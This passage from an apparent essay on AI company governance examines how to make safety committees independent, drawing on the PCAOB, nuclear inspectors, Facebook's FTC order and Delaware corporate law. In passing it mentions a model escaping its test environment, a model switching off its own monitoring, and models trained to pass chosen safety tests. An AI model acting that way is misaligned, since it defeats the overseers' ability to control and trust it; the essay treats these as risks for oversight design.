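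Extending the ban to every AI company would be stricter, but it might deter the people a committee most needs. A 35-year-old safety researcher could fall behind in her field if she had to stay out of the industry for two years, though a retired official may not mind. The trust could pay former members half their fee during the ban, as long as the payment did not depend on how they had voted.

### Independence without a motive

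Even a member free of all these pressures may have little reason to read the evidence carefully. Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law professor at Harvard, raised this problem in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. One lesson he drew, according to Board Agenda, was that independence from executives and investors is not enough. Companies also need ways to "encourage directors to pursue the social goal", which might include outside scrutiny of their decisions and incentives designed for that purpose.

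This argument is correct that all the rules in the table above only remove reasons to make a bad decision, without adding any reason to make a good one.

Tallarita also wanted AI boards to have more "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see risks differently from the people who build the models. He thought the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman might have had too many AI experts. A ban on shares makes recruitment harder, but it could help create this distance by favouring candidates from universities, medicine or nuclear safety over people who have spent their careers at AI companies. The committee would still need some members who could understand the test results.

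Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, doubt that anyone can design the incentives Tallarita wants, because they consider the goal of benefiting society too open-ended. A company can measure profit, but reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity. Overseers who answer to nobody might then restrain the company too little or too much.

Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold Unilever securities. In 2022, against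 the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently.

Fried and Reiter see a similar pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman. The directors nearly destroyed the company's value, and some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. But these researchers might have left anyway, and two cases are not much evidence. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

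Ben & Jerry's directors are only partly comparable to a safety committee. They had a broad mission and used it to take a public position on an international conflict, while a committee that decides whether a model is safe enough to release has a narrower job and fewer ways to pursue its members' other causes. But the case shows that protecting overseers from investors does not guarantee good judgement.

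Investors may resist strict removal protection. The supermajority of shareholders needed to change the powers of Anthropic's trust grows over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Fried and Reiter call this mechanism a "kill switch". They think it lowers the risk to investors but makes the trustees less able to protect the public. A company could reduce that second effect by letting shareholders abolish a failing committee only after a long delay, so that they couldn't use the power to force through a particular launch.

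### Should members earn more when models are safe?

A yearly bonus for avoiding serious accidents would give committee members little motive to be careful if such accidents are rare. Suppose a company pays each member $100,000 for every year in which none of its models causes a serious accident. If a careful committee accepts a 1% chance of an accident each year and a careless one accepts 2%, the careful members can expect to earn $99,000 and the careless ones $98,000, so halving the risk earns each member only $1,000 more a year.

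The bonus would also give members a reason to define "serious accident" narrowly. They might discourage employees from reporting problems, or accept a manager's claim that a model's escape from its test environment was a software fault.

Other measures are just as easy to distort. If members earned a bonus for each refusal, they could collect it by blocking harmless updates and still approve a dangerous model. If the bonus depended on safety test scores, they would gain from choosing easy tests. Engineers could also train a model to do well on the chosen tests without making it safer in ordinary use. Banks had a similar problem before the financial crisis. The Financial Stability Forum noted that staff could influence the models that valued their own investments, and that some risks stayed hidden for years.

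One proposed remedy for hidden risks is to delay part of employees' pay until the risks have had time to appear. A safety committee could do the same by holding back $100,000 of each member's fee every year for five years, and cancelling the delayed payments if a disaster occurs. A member with $500,000 held back would lose $10,000 on average by approving a model with a 2% chance of disaster. She would lose nothing by refusing it, however useful it might be. Delayed pay would therefore push members to refuse too often, though the push would be small in this example.

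Careful reading is easier to reward, because the company can arrange a test with a known answer. Each year, an external evaluator could add a serious but invented test result to a few of the committee's files. Members who found it would receive $20,000, and the evaluator would tell the committee it was invented before they voted. This resembles the back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat.

Managers could spoil the test by telling members where to look, so only the evaluator should know which files contain invented material. Members might also learn to search for obvious inventions and miss subtler dangers, and a member who notices an alarming result may still misjudge how much it matters. Still, a $20,000 reward would give members a reason to read the files closely without giving them a reason to approve or refuse the model.

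Outside reviewers could examine judgement more directly. Each year they could choose several decisions at random and ask whether the committee had sought the right evidence and explained its reasons well. They should see only what members could have known at the time, since almost any approval looks careless after a disaster. Publishing the review would affect members' reputations but not their pay, and would come close to the outside scrutiny Tallarita suggested.

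## What would change if committee members were public officers?

Flat pay and a single fixed term can stop a committee member from caring about the company's profits, but she remains a private person who gets her powers from the company. As a public officer, she would get her powers from a statute, owe duties to the public, and face criminal penalties if she took part in a decision that affected her own wealth. In the United States, she would probably also lose protection from removal. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and the same reasoning very likely covers federal officers with a legal power to block the release of an AI model.

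### What public office adds

A company can usually renegotiate the charter or contract that gives a private committee its powers, but only a legislature can abolish a public office or narrow its powers. The law also protects a public officer's work. For example, knowingly lying to a federal official about something important is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Larkfield's managers were briefing a private committee when they recorded the sabotaged monitoring as a logging fault on page 212. If its members had been federal officers, a manager who knew the entry was false would have risked prosecution.

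A public officer owes her duties to the public, so she could refuse a release worth $10 billion without having to show that the refusal served the company.

If a committee member were a public officer, the company could not pay her at all, because federal law forbids outsiders to top up an official's salary for her government work. She would also commit a crime if she took part in a matter that affected her own financial interests or those of her spouse or minor children. Regulations exempt small holdings, generally up to $15,000 in a listed company's shares, whereas a member of an audit committee can own billions of dollars' worth. The rules on later employment are looser. In many cases a former official may take a job at the company, though she may never represent it before the government on a specific matter she handled.

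If committee members were public officers, courts and legislators could examine their decisions. The company could ask a judge to set aside a refusal, and the judge would look for reasons that followed from the evidence. Congress could question members in public. A private committee that meets in confidence, as OpenAI's does, faces much less scrutiny. The drawback is that a court could reverse a refusal, even though nobody inside the company could.

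A statute could require each company that trains the most capable models to have a safety committee of five public officers, and forbid any release without their approval. A milder statute could put one public officer on a committee with four private members. She would see everything the others saw, but she would have only one vote in five unless the law also required her signature for a release.

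### Existing models, from the boardroom outwards

American law already places public representatives inside or close to private companies in several ways. The table starts with those nearest the boardroom.

| Model | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can remove | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-appointed directors (Comsat, Fannie Mae) | The president, for a minority of seats | The company | At Fannie Mae, the president, for good cause | Nothing alone; each has one vote |
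| Government-approved directors (foreign-owned defence contractors) | The company or its owner nominates; the government approves | The company | The owner, but the government must approve a successor | Foreign access to secrets |
| Resident inspectors (nuclear plants, large banks) | A regulator | The regulator, largely from fees on the industry | The regulator, under employment rules | Nothing alone; the regulator can issue orders |
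| Audit regulator (PCAOB) | The SEC | A levy on listed companies and brokers | The SEC, at will | Audit firms that break the rules can lose the right to audit listed companies |

### Directors whom the president appoints

Congress created Comsat in 1962 to build a commercial satellite network. It was a private company, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors with the Senate's consent. Communications companies that owned shares elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. The president's appointees had no veto, so the other directors could outvote them.

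Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, became a shareholder-owned company in 1968. The president appointed five of its directors for terms of about a year, and in its later years shareholders elected the other thirteen. The company paid the fees of both the appointed and the elected directors.

Fannie Mae's experience with publicly appointed directors is discouraging. In 2006 its federal regulator concluded that executives had manipulated the company's accounts for years, partly to earn bonuses, while presidential appointees sat on the board. President George W. Bush stopped filling those seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008, a few weeks before the government took control of the failing company.

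The elected directors missed the manipulation too, so this doesn't show that public appointees were worse. It does suggest that a presidential appointment achieves little if the appointee does the same job as every other director. A public officer on a safety committee would have a narrower job and, under the strongest proposal, a veto. One of Fannie Mae's problems would remain, because a president could still weaken public oversight just by leaving seats empty.

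### Directors whom the government approves

Defence contractors with foreign owners offer a closer model for a safety committee. An American company under foreign control cannot ordinarily do secret work for the Pentagon unless it limits its owner's influence. A federal regulation, 32 CFR 117.11, sets out several ways to do this, most of which involve an agreement with the government.

Under one common type, the owner keeps some representatives on the board, but outside directors normally outnumber them. The company or its owner nominates the outside directors, and the government approves or rejects them. They must be US citizens living in the country, qualify for a security clearance and have no previous ties to the company or its owner. Together with managers who hold clearances, they form a permanent "government security committee" of the board, which makes sure the company protects secrets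 and obeys export controls.

Under a stricter type of agreement, the owner gives almost all voting rights to approved Americans and keeps a say only over a few fundamental matters, such as selling or dissolving the company.

The outside directors are private individuals, and the company pays them. Their authority comes largely from what the government can do if the arrangement fails. The government can suspend the company's clearance, which stops the company from winning new secret contracts. An owner who wants to replace an awkward director must also find a successor the government will accept.

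Outsiders know little about how often these committees refuse anything, because much of their work is secret. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Defense Department could not be sure its oversight of such contractors was sufficient. But large firms, including the American arm of Britain's BAE Systems, have worked under these agreements for years, so companies can evidently do business with directors whom a government has vetted.

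An AI company could nominate its own safety committee in the same way, and a public authority could reject any nominee who owned the company's shares or had worked for its chief executive. Getting companies to agree would be difficult. Defence contractors accept vetting because they want secret contracts, while an AI company that earns most of its money from consumers and businesses could refuse it and lose much less. Congress could solve this by requiring every company that trains the most capable models to accept vetting.

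### Inspectors who work on site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. They are federal employees with access to almost everything in the plant. The Commission generally moves them after seven years at most, so that they do not grow too close to the people they watch. They report to the Commission, which can shut down a reactor, but they cannot do so themselves.

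Public officers can still favor a company, as the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows. In 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the plant's owner to check the reactor's lid for cracks by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the Commission let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had been on site while the damage grew. The Commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had largely driven the decision to wait, although nobody at the Commission stood to gain from the owner's profits.

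Large banks have resident examiners too. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on complex trades while dozens of federal examiners worked on its premises. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had withheld important information about the trades from its main regulator. Working on site does not help inspectors much if they don't know which questions to ask.

Some AI companies have promised a private version of this arrangement. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and would share more soon.

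An evaluator with this access to OpenAI's internal messages might have noticed the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack and told the safety committee without waiting for a manager's briefing.

However, Amodei's pledge covers access, and an evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw also needs someone who can act on it. A nuclear inspector can call on an agency with the power to close the plant, but an embedded evaluator depends on the company's own committee or on publicity, and her employer may want another contract from the company. Anthropic could also withdraw the pledge, since it was voluntary.

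Both companies are also due to hire an outside auditor under the White House Accord by December 31. They could meet both commitments by giving that auditor the same access as an employee. The contracts will matter more than the pledges, especially if they let the auditor report directly to the safety committee and stop the company from ending the auditor's access after a bad report.

### A private body with a public board

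The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is legally a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also led to the audit committee rules, created the board to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies.

The U.S. Code's *Establishment; administrative provisions* (2009) establishes a five-member board with many of the protections a safety committee would need. Members work full time, hold no other job and serve at most two five-year terms. They may take no money from an audit firm except a fixed pension for past work. Exactly two members must be current or former certified accountants, so the board has some expertise but the profession cannot hold a majority. Members may not represent anyone before the board for a year after leaving.

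A levy on listed companies and brokers provides most of the board's money. The SEC (2026) approved a levy of $306 million for the year, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million. No audit firm can cut off the board's funding by refusing to pay. Because the board is private, it can pay close to industry salaries, and its members earned far more than ordinary federal officials.

The board can permanently bar a firm from auditing listed companies, but the SEC can change the board's penalties and must approve its rules.

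The law originally protected members from removal as well. Under the U.S. Code, the SEC could dismiss a member only for wilfully breaking the law, wilfully abusing her authority or failing without good reason to enforce the rules. An accounting firm that had received a critical inspection report challenged this protection. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010).

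The Court objected to two layers of protection from dismissal. The SEC could dismiss board members only for cause, and everyone in the case accepted that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. So a president who thought a board member was neglecting her duties could not dismiss her, or dismiss the commissioners merely for keeping her. The justices left the board in place but removed its members' protection, so the SEC has since been able to dismiss them at will.

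The SEC has used this power under both parties. In June 2021, under a Democratic administration, it dismissed the board's chair and announced that it would seek candidates for all five seats. Under a Republican administration, it advertised all five seats again before they were vacant, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). In January 2026 it appointed a new chair and three new members.

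In the same month the SEC cut the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said this brought the salaries closer to "the ethos of public service", CFO Dive reported. He also called the levy a tax on companies and described the SEC's control over the budget as a check on a powerful regulator. These arguments are reasonable, since someone has to keep a body with its own levy from overspending. But members do not have pay independence from the SEC if it can cut their pay by 42%.

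Even money from the levy can be held back. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains that the White House budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to the board, although its money comes from companies. The cuts withhold $20.6 million in 2026. The board got back the $22.8 million withheld the previous year, so the cuts mostly delay the money.

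It is harder to tell whether this control has weakened the board's work. PR Newswire's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall* reported that the board's enforcement was at a multiyear low in 2025. The 2026 pay cuts cannot have caused that, but uncertainty about the board's future might have contributed, since Congress considered merging the board into the SEC in 2025 before dropping the idea. Francine McKenna, who teaches accounting at Montclair State University, told CFO Dive that the smaller budget would constrain enforcement further.

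The SEC has also recruited managers for its own group to investigate auditors. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) infers that this group may take over the board's main enforcement role, although the SEC has not said so. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the board planned to close its office for investors' concerns.

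The PCAOB has therefore protected its members' income much better against pressure from audit firms than against pressure from the government. An AI company would find it hard to influence a safety committee with the same design through its members' pay, but an administration that disliked the committee's decisions could replace its members and halve their pay within a month.

### The AI industry's own standards body

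Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

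The companies had first wanted the government involved, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. In July Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body with US government backing. The White House reportedly drafted an order for a regulator that the government and industry would run together. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, objected publicly, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

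SAFA's planned tasks include accrediting auditors, supporting outside tests before release and setting rules for reporting incidents. It would also define how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. Under that last task, SAFA could define the Accord's "independent" committee to exclude anyone who owns the company's shares.

The plan is weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the SEC oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules. SAFA would have no such overseer, and its membership rules were still undecided in September. A company that disliked a strict definition of independence could decline to join or threaten to leave. SAFA's appointment process is also weaker than the PCAOB's, because a working group of the companies was discussing who should lead SAFA.

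Some of the people under discussion would nevertheless think independently. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR. Another was Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee. If he became SAFA's scientific adviser, he would help to set standards for the company he oversees. 李 cautions that the companies had not approached everyone on the list.

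The timing is awkward too, because the Accord's signatories will probably choose their auditors before SAFA has accredited any.

### Who could appoint and dismiss federal members?

The US Constitution limits who can choose a federal officer. The president appoints the most senior officers with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. Neither an AI company nor a charitable foundation can appoint federal officers, so the foundation that picks Larkfield's committee could no longer do so if the members became federal officers.

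These rules would apply even if the members were called private. Congress declared that the PCAOB was not a government agency, yet both sides in the 2010 case agreed that its members were federal officers because they exercised significant authority under federal law. Members of a government-appointed safety committee that could legally forbid a release would be in much the same position.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court limited Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court ruled six to three that this protection was unconstitutional and overturned a precedent from 1935. It reasoned that the Constitution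 gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him.

The decision directly covers only the Federal Trade Commission. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. The Court counts enforcing a law against private parties as executive power, and forbidding a company to release its product would almost certainly count.

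The decision probably also gives the president more influence over the PCAOB. If he can now dismiss SEC commissioners at will, and they can dismiss board members at will, both layers of protection from dismissal that troubled the Court in 2010 are gone.

There are some exceptions. On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her seat. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's distinct history, while Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes it as a narrow ruling that Trump had not let Cook argue her case. Neither reading helps a new AI committee, which would have no such history.

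Inferior officers are a more promising exception. The Court has twice let Congress restrict the removal of some of them, and *Slaughter* did not expressly overturn those cases. But those officers had limited duties, and it is hard to describe the final say over a model worth billions of dollars as a limited duty. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the language in *Slaughter* was broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

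The Court also left room to protect officials from removal if they exercise "no part of the executive power". So Congress could probably protect the members of a public committee that only gave advice. This would not help anyone who wants the strongest proposal, because members would lose that protection as soon as their refusals became binding.

Congress could still slow political interference. The Congressional Research Service mentions requirements for Senate approval, a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote. Their effect on AI safety would depend on what happens when the committee cannot act. If a president dismissed two members of a five-member committee that needs four present, the committee could not act until the Senate confirmed a replacement. During that time, companies could release no new models if the law required the committee's approval, but they could release any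 model if the law allowed releases unless the committee refused.

The approval rule is safer, and it gives a president who wants releases a reason to keep the seats filled. It would also let a hostile president block an AI company's new products by leaving the seats empty.

*Slaughter* concerns the federal president, so it does not stop a state from giving its own officials fixed terms and removal protection, as far as the state's constitution allows. A state officer could therefore have stronger removal protection than a federal one. Private members whom a government only approves could also have this stronger protection, if their power to refuse a release came from the company's charter rather than from a statute.

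### Divided duties

A public officer who also sat on the company's board would owe duties to both the public and the company. If the committee learned of a dangerous flaw, she might have to warn a regulator immediately as a public officer but keep the flaw secret as a director. Her duties could also conflict over delaying a release, which might protect the public but ruin the shareholders.

The simplest solution is to keep the public officer off the board. She could sit on the safety committee, vote only on safety and leave prices, hiring and strategy to the directors. The statute should put her public duty first, allow her to share safety information with named regulators and protect her from shareholders' lawsuits over honest decisions. It would also need to make leaking trade secrets punishable, or managers would have a good excuse to tell her very little.

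A public officer who is not a director would miss the board's early discussions of plans, which directors hear about months before a safety committee receives a model to review. OpenAI's committee chair can attend board meetings without a vote, and the same right would let a public officer hear these discussions without becoming a director.

### Political pressure

If committee members were public officers, they would face pressure from the government instead of the company, and the two would often want the same outcome. An administration that wants American companies to beat their foreign rivals may want a model on sale as badly as its maker does. But an administration could also have the committee block a release by a company whose chief executive had criticised the president.

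If a committee blocks a safe release, the company's directors have to deal with the damage, while a president may care more about the next election. But voters can remove a president, and people outside an AI company cannot vote for its directors. The Supreme Court relied on this accountability to voters in *Slaughter*. Such accountability works best when voters can see what happened, so a public committee should publish its decisions and any instructions it receives from elected officials.

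A company could also be required to get two approvals, one from a private committee whose members are protected from removal and one from a public officer. Neither an administration that replaced the officer nor a company that influenced the committee would then control both approvals. But a second approval would add another chance of blocking a useful model by mistake, so the requirement makes more sense for the few most capable models than for routine updates.

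### Pay and the revolving door

Ordinary federal salaries are capped at about $200,000 a year, and experienced researchers at leading AI companies can earn several times as much. A government that pays committee members federal salaries may attract people who believe in the work, but it will struggle to find enough who can follow the technical evidence. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry already doubt whether the federal AI testing centre has the expertise and money to examine the newest models properly.

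Congress tried to solve the same problem at the PCAOB by allowing salaries close to private-sector levels. That worked until the SEC decided that members earned too much. A statute could instead fix members' pay for their full terms and apply new rates only to their successors, so that the government could save money in future without punishing members already in office.

Public officers may also come from the industry they oversee, or hope to join it afterwards. The PCAOB's new chair, Jim Logothetis, spent forty years at EY, one of the largest audit firms. He retired in 2019, so he meets the legal requirement that a chair with an accounting background have been out of practice for at least five years. His experience should help him recognise poor audits, but it may also make him sympathetic to the firms.

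A five-year gap is much harder to require in AI. Someone who left an AI company in 2021 would have missed the development of nearly every system the committee now has to judge. A ban on owning shares and a limit on taking industry jobs afterwards would exclude fewer experts. The committee could also reserve a majority of seats for people who have never worked for an AI company, as the PCAOB reserves a majority for non-accountants, and fill the rest with people who have recently built AI models.

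## Can company law let a committee overrule the directors?

A Delaware company can give its safety committee the final decision on releasing a model, but it normally has to put that power in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. If the directors create the committee by passing a resolution, they can abolish it by passing another. Removing a power from the charter is harder because shareholders have to agree. How secure the committee's power is depends largely on who can take it away and how long that would take.

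### Committees created by the board

Under section 141(c) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a company's directors can delegate decisions about releases to a committee. While the delegation lasts, the committee's refusal to allow a release is the company's decision, and the chief executive has to obey it.

If three of a company's nine directors form its safety committee and refuse to release a model, the other six can dissolve the committee or replace its members, and then approve the release themselves. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, held in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024) that choosing a committee's members is part of the board's authority.

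Bylaws can make an override harder, because section 141(b) allows them to require more than a majority of directors for a decision. If the company's bylaws required seven votes out of nine for a release, the three committee members could together block it. But shareholders can amend the bylaws, and many charters let directors do so too. Bylaws also do little to protect members' seats on the board. The National Law Review (2017) reported that a Delaware judge rejected a bylaw at the diet company Nutrisystem that required more than a majority of shares to remove a director.

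### Putting the veto in the charter

Section 141(a) allows a charter to give directors' powers to other people. A charter could therefore forbid the company to release a model without the consent of five outside experts, as Larkfield's does. Laster cites a 1966 case in which Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a charter provision that let a company's general counsel break board deadlocks.

A charter can also give some directors more votes than others. If each of the three safety directors had three votes on releases, they would outvote the other six directors by nine to six. But they could also force through a release that the other six opposed. A rule that no release can go ahead without the safety directors' consent would be closer to a one-way veto.

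Directors normally propose a charter amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. The charter can require a larger majority, such as 80%, and Delaware law then requires the same majority to repeal that rule. This would protect a committee well at a company with thousands of shareholders, but not at one where a founder and two investors hold 85% of the votes. Those three could also sign written consents in a day, while a public company usually needs weeks to arrange a vote.

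Even during a member's term, shareholders can take away her protection from removal. In *Roven v. Cotter* (1988), a director had won a three-year term at a company whose shareholders could remove directors only for cause. The board then proposed a charter amendment that would let shareholders remove him immediately without cause. He asked the court to block the amendment, and it refused.

Laster notes that a charter cannot name directors in advance or give them permanent tenure. It is also unclear whether a charter can require a shareholder's approval before the board acts on a merger, because the statute sets out its own sequence of steps for mergers. It sets out no such sequence for releasing an AI model, so a veto over releases should be more legally secure.

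### Special shares and foundations

A company can also attach the veto to a single "golden share" and give it to a charity or trust. Some charters let directors issue preferred shares on whatever terms they choose. Laster explains that directors with this authority could create a golden share without asking shareholders again, and that its terms would become part of the charter. A willing board could therefore give a safety committee a veto within days.

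The directors would find it harder to take back the golden share, because an amendment that damages the rights of one class of shares generally needs that class's approval. But they might avoid needing that approval by using a merger. In 1936 Delaware's Supreme Court stopped a company from amending its charter to cancel unpaid dividends owed to preferred shareholders, but in 1940 it let another company do much the same thing through a merger. The golden share should therefore carry a right to vote on mergers as well as releases.

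The special share held by Anthropic's trust carries no such veto. A foundation that holds most of a company's votes can likewise replace the directors but not make their decisions, so OpenAI's foundation also relies on a contract. A foundation's own directors can give up this control, though an attorney general may challenge them in court if they neglect the foundation's charitable purpose.

### A contract with a shareholder

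The investment bank Moelis & Company sold shares to the public in 2014. The day before trading began, it signed an agreement not to take 18 kinds of action without prior approval from its founder, Ken Moelis. They included borrowing more than $20 million, hiring senior executives and renaming the company. Moelis could also choose a majority of the directors and fill a matching share of the seats on every committee. By 2024 he owned only about 6.5% of the company's equity, though he still had 40.4% of the votes.

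A shareholder sued, and Laster ruled most of the agreement invalid in February 2024. Companies often sign contracts that restrict their directors, such as a loan agreement that forbids dividends. But the purpose of this agreement was to control how the company made decisions, and it had no connection to a loan or any other commercial deal. Laster concluded that the directors managed the company only as far as Moelis, the founder, allowed. Moelis could have had most of the same powers lawfully if the company had put them in its charter.

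Delaware's legislature disagreed with this result. On July 17, 2024, the governor signed an amendment permitting such contracts, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). Under the amendment, section 122(18) in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*, a company may promise a current or future shareholder that it will not take a specified action without the approval of "1 or more persons or bodies". For example, a company could sell one share to a charity and promise the charity that it will not release any model the safety committee has refused.

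In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the court found the shareholder had sued too late, nine years after the agreement. The court did not decide whether the founder's powers were lawful. Because the company could have put those powers in its charter, the court treated the agreement as one a judge might cancel after a timely challenge, rather than as void from the start.

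A contract is easier to arrange than a charter amendment, but the company and the shareholder can agree to end it, so the choice of shareholder is crucial. A charity that depends on the company's donations would be a poor choice. The contract should also let the shareholder ask a judge to block a release. If the shareholder could only claim damages, it might get almost nothing, since the release might raise the value of its one share. Shareholders might also be able to defeat the contract by amending the charter, because section 122(18) makes contract terms that conflict with the charter unenforceable.

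The charity could leave the safety committee to judge the models, and promise to withhold its consent whenever the committee refused a release. In a case the Delaware Courts published in 2024, a founder with powers like Moelis's had made a similar promise. The founder had signed a second contract, agreeing to consent whenever a board committee found that an action was in the company's best interests.

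### A regulator's order: Facebook's privacy committee

In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, now Meta, for breaking an earlier privacy order. The settlement also required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee of its board. The FTC wanted to end Mark Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. He was chief executive and held most of the votes, so he could otherwise have replaced any director who challenged him.

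A separate nominating committee, also independent, chose the privacy committee's members. According to the FTC, only a supermajority of the board could dismiss them. The privacy committee approved the compliance officers who ran Facebook's privacy programme, and neither Zuckerberg nor any other employee could remove them. An outside assessor, whom the FTC could approve or remove, reported to the committee every quarter. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers had to certify separately that the company was complying, and a false certification could bring criminal penalties.

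Control over compliance officers would be especially useful to an AI safety committee. An engineer who finds that a model has switched off its own monitoring is more likely to report it plainly if the product managers cannot fire her. Larkfield's committee had no one with that protection.

But Facebook's privacy committee could not veto new products. It oversaw the privacy programme, while executives and the full board decided what to launch and which data to collect. The order also left the members free to own Facebook shares. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change the financial incentives behind the violations.

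In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the 2019 order too. It proposed to stop Meta from launching new or modified products until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied. Meta denied wrongdoing and challenged the FTC in court. The FTC evidently wanted a direct check on launches that the original settlement had not included, though its accusation doesn't prove that the committee failed.

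Directors cannot cancel a regulator's order by themselves, but the regulator can agree to relax it, and the FTC's 2019 order against Facebook lasts only 20 years. The FTC had unusual leverage in that case because Facebook had already broken one order and wanted to settle. If its current investigation of AI companies finds violations, the FTC could seek similar safety committees in a settlement.

### Who can undo each arrangement

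The table compares the ways a company can make a committee's refusal binding, starting with a plain board resolution.

| Source of the committee's power | Who can take it away | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A majority of the directors | Usually none |
| Bylaw | Shareholders, and often the directors | A shareholder vote, if the directors cannot act alone |
| Charter provision | Directors and shareholders together | The majority that the charter requires |
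| Golden share | The company with the holder's consent, or possibly through a merger | The holder's right to vote on both |
| Controlling foundation | The foundation's directors | Charity law, if an attorney general enforces it |
| Contract with a shareholder | The company and that shareholder | The shareholder's willingness to refuse |
| Regulator's order | The regulator or a court | Legal procedure and public attention |

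### Committees that decide in place of conflicted directors

Delaware companies already let committees decide in place of the full board when other directors have a conflict of interest. A common case is a merger with the company's controlling shareholder, who wants to pay as little as possible and may have chosen most of the directors. The board creates a special committee of directors with no stake in the other side of the deal, and the committee negotiates for the other shareholders.

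The Delaware Code, as amended in 2025, gives companies a reason to let such a committee negotiate and reject a deal. If the board expressly grants that power and a majority of the committee approves the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, shareholders generally cannot win damages over the conflict of interest. The committee must have at least two members, and the board must find that each is disinterested. A deal in which the controlling shareholder buys out all the others also needs the approval of shareholders who have no conflict.

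The directors can still override the committee's refusal, but the deal then loses the protection that the committee's approval would have given. Its backers may then have to win over the other shareholders or prove in court that the terms were fair. That can be expensive. In 2011 a Delaware judge ordered the controlling shareholder of Southern Peru Copper to pay the company about $2 billion, including interest, for selling it a mining business at too high a price. A special committee had approved the purchase, but its mandate was only to "evaluate" the deal.

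Companies also use special litigation committees to decide whether a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors should continue, because directors accused of wrongdoing cannot fairly make that decision. In *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), a company's board had appointed a committee of two new directors to investigate such a lawsuit and declared in advance that their decision would be final and binding on the company. The committee wanted the lawsuit dismissed.

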